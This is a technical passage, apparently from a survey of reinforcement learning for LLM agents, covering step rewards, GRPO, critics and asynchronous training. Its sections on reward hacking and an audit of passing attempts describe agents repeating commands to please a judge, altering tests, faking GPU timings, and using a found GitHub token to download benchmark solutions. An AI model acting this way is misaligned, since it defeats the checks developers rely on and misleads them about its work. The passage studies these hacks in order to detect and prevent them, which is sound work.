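Their agent first explores the task and writes a plan with several stages, such as finding the cause of a bug and testing the repair. A language model turns the plan into conditions, written in the formal language Lean, that should hold before and after each stage. The model then assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Code checks the conditions where it can, and a judging model assesses the rest, so some verdicts remain uncertain despite the formal notation.

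The whole attempt gets an outcome score $\alpha$ of 1 or −1, and each stage gets a score $\beta$ of 1 or −1. The reward for a step in that stage is

$$r = \alpha + \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } \alpha = -1. \end{cases}$$

In a successful attempt, steps in a good stage get 1.5 and steps in a bad stage get 0.5. In a failed attempt, they get −0.8 and −1.2. The outcome still matters most, since even a bad stage of a successful attempt scores higher than a good stage of a failed one. A third score penalises individual tool calls for faults such as pointless repetition. A step with such a fault gets −1 or less, even in a successful attempt.

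The researchers use these extra scores only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed, because outcomes alone then provide little or no signal. For other tasks, the reward is just the outcome.

They compared this method with outcome-only RL by training Qwen3.5-9B on software tasks for 30 steps. With outcome rewards alone, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose for 15 steps, then fell to about its starting level by step 20. With the extra rewards, the score rose throughout. The new method also did better when they trained on terminal tasks for 80 steps. But the outcome-only run on software tasks was unstable, and other groups have trained successfully with outcome rewards, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

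The more informative experiment removed only the penalties for tool calls. The final score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 56.0% to 49.4%, and the trained model repeated commands 66.8% more often than the original model. It had learned to satisfy the judge with pointless actions. For example, if a condition required several attempts to fix and retest the code, the agent could run the same test repeatedly without fixing anything. This behaviour almost disappeared with the penalties in place. Step-level rewards can provide more signal, but the model can also learn to exploit each new score.

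### How agents exploit their rewards

Reward hacking is a particular problem on hard tasks, where the intended method rarely works. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 90 use the intended method, which works a tenth of the time, and 10 use a shortcut that always works. Then 9 attempts are rewarded for the intended method and 10 for the shortcut. More than half of the rewarded attempts are hacks, so RL will make the shortcut more common.

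For software tasks, a simple hack is to alter the tests. The agent in the `stats.py` example could delete the failing test or change its expected result. Trainers can prevent this by restoring the original tests before scoring. The agent could instead hard-code the expected outputs for the test inputs. Hidden tests with different inputs would catch this, unless the agent can find them.

Models that write GPU kernels have further ways to inflate their scores, because speed is part of the score. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model created extra queues of GPU work, which distorted the timing and made the kernel appear 18 times faster, although the computation had not changed. Capping the speed bonus at 16 would not have stopped this, because the false result would still have earned the maximum.

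The correctness check can also have a loophole. *Kevin* (2025), a project on the same type of task, found that a kernel could pass after computing only part of its output. The check ran the reference program first, and the correct values were probably still in memory when the kernel ran. The researchers fixed this by running the kernel before the reference program.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot penalises several known shortcuts when training Kimi K3. In GPU-kernel tasks, these include storing the results for earlier inputs, using less precise numbers to save time, and replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations. Replay reduces the time spent launching the operations without improving the kernel. *CUDA-L1* treats replay as a legitimate optimisation and uses it to build stronger baselines, so whether it counts as a hack depends on what the developers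 want the model to learn.

In web development tasks, Kimi K3 gets no reward if its project fails to build or if it fakes the required result. For example, an agent asked to build a live sales chart could submit a picture of one. A screenshot might not reveal the difference, so the verifier has to interact with the page. Moonshot can run these checks on a disposable copy of the sandbox so that they don't change the original.

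Agents with internet access can also search for solutions. The K2 Team put a GitHub access token in its sandboxes so that agents could make more requests to the site. By mistake, the token initially also gave access to the team's private repositories, which contained solutions to the tasks. An agent that used these solutions could have passed every test with a correct program, and a verifier that checked only the final files would have found nothing wrong.

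### An audit of successful attempts

The K2 Team measured how often its finished 375-billion-parameter model passed tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by exploiting something in the environment. The model made eight attempts at each of 89 tasks and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. For each pass, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the full trajectory, the task description, the reference solution and the verifier's output, then decided whether the agent had exploited the environment or solved the task through its own reasoning.

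It flagged 24 of the 500 passes, or 4.8%:

| What the agent did | Flagged passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in a setup or generator script | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the original open-source project | 5 |
| Used correct results hidden in the supplied files, such as the repository's history | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests | 4 |
| Manipulated the program or script that decided the result | 2 |

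Counting these attempts as failures lowers the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. All 24 came from 10 tasks, and all five copied fixes came from a single task. This suggests that opportunities to hack depended heavily on how particular environments were built, and that closing a few leaks would remove many of the hacks.

One task required the agent to recover records from an encrypted database log. When the agent opened the database, the software deleted the log. The agent then found a GitHub token in the sandbox, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and downloaded a copy of the log along with the solution. It recovered the records itself, and all of them were correct. Restoring the original tests would not have exposed the download, because the agent had not changed the tests.

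The agent wrote "Jackpot" in its analysis when it found the solution. The word appeared in four of the 500 passing trajectories, and the judge flagged all four. But a search for the word would have found only a sixth of the flagged cases, and penalising it might teach a model to omit the word while still using the leaked answers.

Without this second review, all 24 attempts would have counted as ordinary successes. During RL, they would have earned the full reward, and the rising score would have looked like progress. The review caught them because the judge had access to the agent's trajectory as well as its output. The judge could still miss a hack that left no clear sign in the trajectory, or flag a legitimate method by mistake. The K2 Team gives no error rate for the judge, so the true share could be higher or lower than 4.8%.

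The audit also covered only terminal tasks, which have tests and reference solutions. The knowledge-work expert's reward came from a judging model, so some of its 11-point gain in task score could come from learning what that judge scores highly rather than from doing better work. The training scores come from the same judge, so they cannot be used to measure how much. To find out, people or an independent judge with different weaknesses would have to compare the files the expert produced before and after training.

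## Reinforcement learning over many steps

A verifier gives an attempt a single score, even if the attempt took hundreds of tool calls. RL has to use that score to adjust the probabilities of the thousands of tokens the model wrote.

### From a score to a gradient

Let $r(\tau)$ be the verifier's score for a trajectory $\tau$, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces it. RL tries to maximise the expected score,

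$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau).$$

The score of a given trajectory does not depend on the weights, so only its probability changes. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \right].$$

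A trainer can estimate this average by sampling attempts. The environment's tokens drop out of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, as the section on tool calls showed. With the mask $m_k$ equal to 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for all others, this leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(\tau) \sum_k m_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}) \right].$$

Following the policy gradient raises the log-probability of each token the model generated, in proportion to the score of the whole attempt.

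If scores are 0 or 1, failed attempts contribute nothing to this sum. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline $b$, such as the model's average score on the task. A baseline that does not depend on the attempt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \right] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = 0.$$

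The difference $r(\tau) - b$ is the advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A good baseline $b$ makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The model makes $G$ attempts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt's advantage is

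$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the `stats.py` repair and two of them pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the other six.

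If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights, however different the attempts were. The standard deviation is also zero, so trainers usually discard such groups. The K2 Team samples extra tasks to keep the batch full.

Trainers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, so the policy they are updating is no longer quite the one that generated the data. The full GRPO objective allows for this:

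$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_k m_{i,k} \min\Big( \rho_{i,k} A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i \Big) \right],$$

$$\rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{i,k} \mid x_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_{i,k} \mid x_{i,<k})}.$$

- $x_{i,k}$ is token $k$ of attempt $i$, and $x_{i,<k}$ is everything before it in the context.
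- $m_{i,k}$ is the mask, and $N_i = \sum_k m_{i,k}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the attempts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training.
- $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability ratio, which shows how much more or less likely the token has become.
- $\epsilon$ sets the clipping range, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearest limit.

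Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the policy gradient with each attempt averaged over its tokens. In later updates, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the incentive to make a token from a successful attempt more likely once its ratio exceeds 1.2, or to make a token from a failed attempt less likely once its ratio falls below 0.8. The original method also penalizes moving too far from a reference model, but several recent agent projects, including *K2-Horizon*, omit this penalty.

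The two divisions in the formula affect how much each attempt counts. Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or fails. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half succeed. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this division out. Dividing by $N_i$ gives every attempt equal weight, so a long attempt cannot dominate the update. But it also means that each token in a failed attempt of 50,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 5,000.

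### One reward for hundreds of calls

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *ProCAP* (2026), a paper on dividing credit more finely, points out that this rewards harmful turns in successful attempts and penalises useful ones in failed attempts. In the `stats.py` example, a successful attempt might include a pointless web search, and a failed one probably began by correctly running the tests.

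Comparing attempts corrects some of these mistakes. Suppose all eight attempts start by running the tests. The two successful attempts each raise the probability of that call by 1.73 units, and the six failed ones each lower it by 0.58, so the effects cancel (ignoring differences in length). If only the two successful attempts and one failed attempt check where else the function is used, the probability of that check rises by $2 \times 1.73 - 0.58 = 2.88$ units. Over many tasks, useful actions should appear more often in successes than in failures.

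The difficulty is the amount of data this takes. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, estimated how closely the gradient from a batch of $B$ attempts points in the true direction. The expected cosine of the angle between them is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}},$$

where $c$ measures how well the method's average gradient points in the right direction, and the noise scale $\nu$ measures how much single attempts vary around that average. A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$.

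In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200. If $c$ is 1, the expected cosine at a noise scale of 4,032 is 0.18 with 128 attempts and 0.58 with 2,048. These measurements come from small control problems, not language models, but they illustrate why long tasks need larger batches or a better way to assign credit.

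### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, assign some of the credit by step. Their method, GiGPO, finds environment states that occurred more than once, either in different attempts or within the same one, and compares what happened after each action taken there.

Suppose two agents reach the same page of search results in an online shop. One opens the wrong item at step 2, goes back, opens the right item at step 4 and buys it at step 5. The other clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. GiGPO discounts the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every step between the action and the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, opening the right item gets 0.90, opening the wrong item gets 0.73 and going to the next page gets 0. The mean is 0.54, so the step advantages are +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54.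 Opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because that attempt eventually succeeded, but less than opening the right one.

GiGPO adds this step advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Feng and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, the household game, and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.1 million products. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and averaged each success rate over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
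|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (learned critic) | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations took about half a second of each roughly 363-second training iteration. That is about 0.15% of the iteration time, although the paper reports less than 0.002%.

These two benchmarks suit the method because their states often repeat. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one action. Repetition is much rarer in a code repository. Two attempts at the `stats.py` repair share a state until they edit the file differently, and may never share one again. If no states repeat, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

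Later work has refined this approach. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that varies the balance between attempt-level and step-level credit according to how improbable the model's own response was. The paper reports that this method had the highest average success rates of those compared on the same two benchmarks. In *ARISE*, Feng, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate separate advantages from a judge's verdicts on behaviour, so a group of eight failures can still affect the weights if some attempts met a criterion that others missed.

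### Learning a critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipping, trains a second network called a critic. The critic's output $V(h_t)$ predicts the final score from the history so far. For a task with a single reward at the end and no discounting, the advantage at step $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \left[ V(h_{t+l+1}) - V(h_{t+l}) \right],$$

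with the actual score in place of the last prediction. If $\lambda = 0$, an action's credit is the change in the prediction that immediately follows it. Suppose the critic predicts a 30% chance of success after the error report in the `stats.py` repair, and 90% after the correct edit. The edit then gets an advantage of +0.6, even if the agent later ruins the repair. If $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the final score minus $V(h_t)$, so the critic only supplies a baseline. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but rely more on a critic that may be wrong.

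According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers have largely abandoned critics because they need more memory, complicate training and can make unreliable predictions. To see when a critic helps, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks with and without one at several batch sizes. With batches of 128 and 512 attempts, PPO, which uses a critic, scored up to 5.9 points higher on the terminal benchmarks than the method without one. With batches of 2,048, the two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other.

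PPO with 128 attempts per batch performed as well as GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per batch, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation. So PPO's critic is most useful when collecting large batches of attempts is impractical.

The evidence for terminal tasks comes from one training run per setting. The critic also had access to the grading tests and the intended final state, which are not available for every task. But the same pattern appeared in maths and in most of the control problems, where longer tasks generally required larger batches for GRPO to catch up. In the table from Feng and colleagues, PPO is far behind GRPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model and slightly ahead with the larger one, so batch size is unlikely to be the only factor.

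### How training fails

RL can stop improving a model after early gains, or even undo them. One cause is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. RL makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely, so later attempts resemble earlier successes more closely. If this goes too far, all attempts at a task become nearly identical and get the same score, which leaves GRPO with no signal. In *K2-Horizon*, entropy collapsed in the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, during RL on maths. The K2 Team alternated between maths and coding, after which the maths scores could rise again.

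Clipping contributes to the problem because it restricts rare tokens most. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, training stops pushing up the probability of a token that started at 1% once it passes 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with Python, raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability to let rare tokens' probabilities rise further.

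Some teams also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the model's output probabilities spread out. The K2 Team uses one for its knowledge-work and search experts. Shang and colleagues removed theirs because it can make entropy grow uncontrollably, until the model's output becomes too random for training to continue.

Models can also fail by producing long, repetitive output. The K2 Team's models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters were prone to loops after extensive training on long tasks. The team collected examples of these loops and briefly trained the models further to prefer other continuations. This removed nearly all runaway outputs, with the largest gains on agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, where one endless call can stall a whole attempt.

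Trainers also have to decide what to do with attempts that run out of context. The K2 Team counts these attempts' scores in the group's mean and standard deviation but masks all their tokens, so the model isn't penalised for running out of context. But nothing directly discourages it from doing so, which may be one reason more of the search expert's attempts ended this way as training went on.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that models trained under strict token limits often failed to use extra tokens when a hard problem needed them. To avoid this, the Kimi Team alternates between training phases with and without a token budget, and applies the budget only to problems the model already solves often enough. This shortened the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25% to 30% with little effect on its scores.

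Outcome rewards can also allow errors in tool calls to persist. Shang and colleagues found that in correct attempts under ordinary GRPO, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first, then levelled off at about 10% for one model and 15% for another. An attempt with several failed calls earned the same reward as one with none. They therefore generated more attempts than they needed and kept the successes with the fewest errors, along with a random selection of the failures. The error rate then continued to fall. The K2 Team instead subtracts penalties from the score. Shang and colleagues avoid penalties because a model can learn to exploit them.

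An attempt can also fail through no fault of the model, for example when a sandbox crashes. If one of the two successful `stats.py` repairs crashed before scoring and the trainer recorded a zero, its correct actions would get an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73. The K2 Team discards the whole group in such cases because crashes are more common in long attempts with many tool calls, so the remaining attempts would give a biased baseline.

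### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

RL systems usually generate attempts with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. Given the same weights and text, the two programs should assign the same probability to every token, but they do the arithmetic differently, so the probabilities differ slightly. The data therefore comes from a slightly different policy than the update calculation assumes.

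*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated this effect by comparing training with and without the mismatch. Small differences in token probabilities were enough on their own to make training collapse.

The usual remedy is to weight each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, up to a limit. The K2 Team caps this weight at 2. The Kimi Team ignores any token whose ratio is outside a fixed range, whether its advantage is positive or negative, and found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. Both methods also correct for attempts generated by a slightly older version of the model.

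A fixed cap on the ratio treats tokens unevenly. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the mismatch behaves like a shift in log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, and that the size of this shift depends much less on the token's probability than the ratio does. For example, a shift of 0.5 multiplies a probability of 1% by 1.64 but a probability of 99% by only 1.004. A cap of 2 can never affect a token that the sampler gave a probability above 50%, however large the shift. The paper proposes limiting the shift instead, which caps the ratio more tightly for more probable tokens. This method had the best average results of those tested on three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

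### A recipe study on travel planning

Most papers on RL for agents change one part of the method and keep their own choices for the rest. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) varies five factors within one setup: the reward, model size, training tasks, algorithm and tool reliability.

The study used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches a local database with six tools and writes an itinerary that satisfies a budget, personal preferences and common-sense rules. It fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 1,198 successful demonstrations, averaging 9.2 tool calls each. It then trained the models with GRPO, by default on 1,000 new tasks with eight attempts per task.

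The rewards differed in how much partial credit they gave. The detailed reward added up every measure of success, including the share of individual checks passed. The broad reward counted only whether the plan met all the common-sense rules, all the user's constraints, or both. The outcome reward required complete success, and the staged reward moved from the detailed reward to the outcome reward during training. These are the success rates on 1,000 test tasks:

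| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Detailed | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Broad | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Outcome only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, while larger ones do better with detailed rewards throughout. The table only weakly supports this. With 1,000 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and at 1.5 billion parameters the staged reward beats the outcome reward by 1.1 points. The benefits of RL itself and of a larger model are much clearer.

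The detailed reward also made the model worse at a different task. On seven sets of factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 41.9% after SFT to 36.7% after RL with this reward. RL with the broad reward instead raised the average to 42.9%. The model seems to have learned habits specific to travel planning from the detailed reward.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of training tasks from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate from 37.5% to 49.9%. Using 2,000 tasks added less than a point and lowered the average on the factual questions from 35.0% to 32.2%. The mix of difficulty had a larger effect than the number of tasks. The success rate was 25.9% after training on only hard tasks, 45.3% on only easy tasks, and 49.9% on a mixture. With only hard tasks, the model probably succeeded too rarely to learn much.

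The study also compared GRPO with two algorithms that encourage exploration. DAPO discards groups in which all the scores are equal, and ARPO starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain. At 1.5 billion parameters, DAPO scored 36.9% and ARPO 37.5%, compared with 30.1% for GRPO. At 7 billion, GRPO scored 62.8% and the others about 58%, and ARPO needed 547 GPU-hours to GRPO's 368. However, the comparison at 1.5 billion used the broad reward, which gave GRPO its lowest score of the four rewards at that size. With the staged reward, GRPO reached 34.9%, which closed much of the gap.

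Wu and colleagues made tool calls fail at random during training and tested the model with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% had little effect, but a 10% rate clearly lowered the success rate. The LongCat Team's training with noise did not lower normal scores, but its model was much larger and the noise increased gradually, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

The study covered one simulated environment and models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also varied one factor at a time, so the best choice for one factor may depend on another, as it did with the reward and the algorithm.

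### K2-Horizon's settings

The K2 Team published the settings it used to train the five experts for its 375-billion-parameter model:

| Expert | Attempts per task | Tasks per batch | Attempts per batch | Context (tokens) | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 32 | 64 | 2,048 | 128,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tool use | 128 | 16 | 2,048 | 128,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Search | 32 | 64 | 2,048 | 96,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
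| Reasoning | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 64,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instruction following | 8 | 128 | 1,024 | 128,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stayed constant for reasoning. It rose to its peak over the first ten steps for the others, and for search it dropped to a tenth of the peak after step 20.

The batches for the three agentic experts are the same size as the largest in Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, and at that size a critic no longer helped. This fits the K2 Team's choice of GRPO, although a model almost a hundred times larger may behave differently. For a fixed batch size, more attempts per task give a more accurate baseline but mean fewer tasks. The tool-use expert has the most attempts per task, with 128 at each of only 16 tasks.

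The attempts in a group must also run under the same conditions, or comparing them is unfair. So when the K2 Team randomises the names and descriptions of the search tools, it keeps them the same for all attempts at one task.

Attempts used more tokens as training progressed. The knowledge-work expert's average rose from 27,100 to 35,900 tokens, while the number of turns fell from 20 to 14. The search expert's average rose from 53,700 to 62,000 tokens, about 84% of which were tool output. The team cautions that long attempts finish later and end up in later batches, so these figures may overstate the change in behaviour.

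### Training an agent to direct others

An agent that works through a long task alone takes more time and fills more of its context with every step. *Kimi K2.5* describes a way to train an agent to divide the work. In Agent Swarm, an orchestrator can create sub-agents, give each a task and run them in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context and returns only its results.

The Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier checkpoints, and their results enter the orchestrator's history as observations, which the mask excludes from the loss. This simplifies credit assignment, because if all the agents were trained together, it would be hard to tell whether a wrong final answer came from the orchestrator dividing the task badly or from a sub-agent's mistake. The drawback is that the sub-agents never learn to work better with the orchestrator.

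The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The main term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. The orchestrator tends to do everything itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating sub-agents. It could exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on $r_{\text{perf}}$.

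The team limits each attempt by its critical steps instead of its total steps. The critical steps in each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 in total. Splitting the 30-step subtask into two 15-step halves would reduce the count to 16, but adding a fourth sub-agent for a new subtask would not reduce it. The training tasks are too large for one agent to finish within its limits, but the prompts do not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

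The Kimi Team tested Agent Swarm on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect many facts from the web. Agent Swarm achieved an item-level F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. This score combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items found. Agent Swarm also reached the same F1 levels 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with larger speedups at higher levels.

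On BrowseComp, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. Much of that gain probably comes from the additional context, since a single agent that discarded its old history when the context filled up reached 74.9%. The latency figures measure only elapsed time. Several sub-agents working at once can finish sooner while using more tokens in total, and the report doesn't compare total computation.

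## Running reinforcement learning with slow tools and many sandboxes

RL cannot update a model until some attempts have finished, and an agent's attempts can take anywhere from a single search to hours of building and testing a large program. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one week in early 2026, the median sandbox container in DeepSeek's production system lasted 17.4 minutes, but 1% lasted more than three hours.

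With lifetimes like these, a batch of 2,048 attempts, the size the K2 Team used for its agentic experts, would include about 20 that ran for over three hours. Half the batch would finish within 18 minutes, so if the trainer waited for every attempt, the GPUs would have less and less to do for hours.

### Waiting, pausing or overlapping

In synchronous training, the model generates a full batch and the trainer updates the weights before the next batch starts. All the data comes from the current policy, but each update has to wait for the slowest attempt to finish. *GLM-5* describes several ways to speed up that attempt, including 8-bit arithmetic and predicting several tokens at once. The GLM-5 Team also uses separate hardware for reading long histories and for writing new tokens, because on shared hardware, reading a long history can delay writing in other attempts.

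With partial rollouts, the trainer doesn't wait for every attempt to finish. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot pauses generation once a set fraction of the attempts has finished, updates the model on those, and resumes the others in the next round. The same GPUs alternate between generating and training, which keeps an experiment with a million-token context within a few hundred GPUs.

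Fully asynchronous training runs generation and training on separate GPUs, and neither waits for the other. The GLM-5 Team trained its agent this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a 250-billion-parameter Korean model, also describes a fully asynchronous system, and *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous training at Amazon. Slow tools still slow these systems down, because an attempt waiting for a tool takes up one of a limited number of slots.

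| | Synchronous | Partial rollouts | Fully asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the trainer updates | After the whole batch finishes | After a set share finishes | Whenever enough finished attempts arrive |
| Unfinished attempts | None | Pause and resume later | Keep running |
| Source of the data | Current policy | Several policies in long attempts | Often older policies |

New weights can arrive while an attempt is still in progress. The model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reread the whole context for each new token, but the new weights would produce different results. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, compare three options. The system can switch to the new weights and recompute the cache, which for a 100,000-token history means reading all 100,000 tokens again.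 It can switch and keep the old cache, but the next tokens then come from a mixture that matches neither policy. Or it can finish the attempt with the old weights, which avoids both problems but makes the data older.

### Why old attempts bias the update

The policy gradient is an average over attempts by the current policy. If an older policy made the attempts, the average reflects the older policy's behavior instead.

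Suppose a model can approach a task in two ways. Approach A succeeds 60% of the time and approach B 40%. The old policy chose each half the time, but the current policy chooses A 80% of the time. The old attempts have an average score of 0.50, while the current policy's average is 0.56. Half of the old attempts also use approach B, which the current policy chooses only 20% of the time.

Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each attempt by how much more or less likely it has become:

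$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[ \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\, r(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \right].$$

In the example, attempts with A get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and attempts with B a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which brings the estimated average back to 0.56.

For a long attempt, however, the exact weight is the product of one ratio for every token the model wrote. If each of 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the product is about 22,000, and that one attempt outweighs the rest of the batch. Trainers therefore weight each token by its own ratio, as GRPO does. This corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose that token, but not for how likely it is to reach the same situation. The remaining error grows as the data ages, so asynchronous systems also have to limit the data's age.

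### GLM-5's asynchronous training, step by step

In *GLM-5*'s system, a central orchestrator runs more than 1,000 attempts at once. Each type of task has its own service for running attempts and computing rewards, and the orchestrator controls how many attempts come from each type. All requests from one attempt go to the same group of GPUs, which already holds the attempt's cache, so the GPUs only have to process the new tokens each turn.

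When enough attempts have finished, the orchestrator sends them to the training GPUs. After every $K$ updates, the trainer copies the new weights to the generating GPUs. A long attempt can therefore begin under one version of the model and end several versions later. The GLM-5 Team made five changes to keep training stable under these conditions.

**Recording exact tokens.** Many systems return an attempt as text, which the trainer splits into tokens again. The same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. For example, the model might write "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able", while the trainer's tokenizer produces one. The trainer would then adjust the probability of a token the model never chose, and every later position would shift. A gateway between the agents and the model prevents this by recording the token IDs as the model generates them.

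**Ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much.** An exact correction would need the old policy's probabilities, and keeping every past version of a 744-billion-parameter model is impractical. The team instead uses the probability recorded when the model sampled each token. If $\rho_k$ is the current probability of token $k$ divided by the recorded one, the token's weight is

$$f(\rho_k) = \begin{cases} \rho_k & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell < \rho_k < 1+\epsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

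Like the Kimi Team's rule, GLM-5's rule is stricter than GRPO's clipping. Suppose a token in a failed attempt has become 1.5 times as likely since the model wrote it. GRPO still applies the full penalty, but GLM-5's rule ignores the token if 1.5 is outside the range. This avoids extreme updates but also discards some useful corrections.

**Resetting the optimizer.** An optimizer smooths its steps with running averages of recent gradients. The team clears these averages whenever the generating GPUs receive new weights, because it considers learning from a new policy's attempts a different optimization problem.

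**Dropping stale attempts.** The system logs every model version that contributed to an attempt. If the oldest, $w_0$, is more than $\tau$ versions behind the current version, $w'$, the trainer discards the whole attempt.

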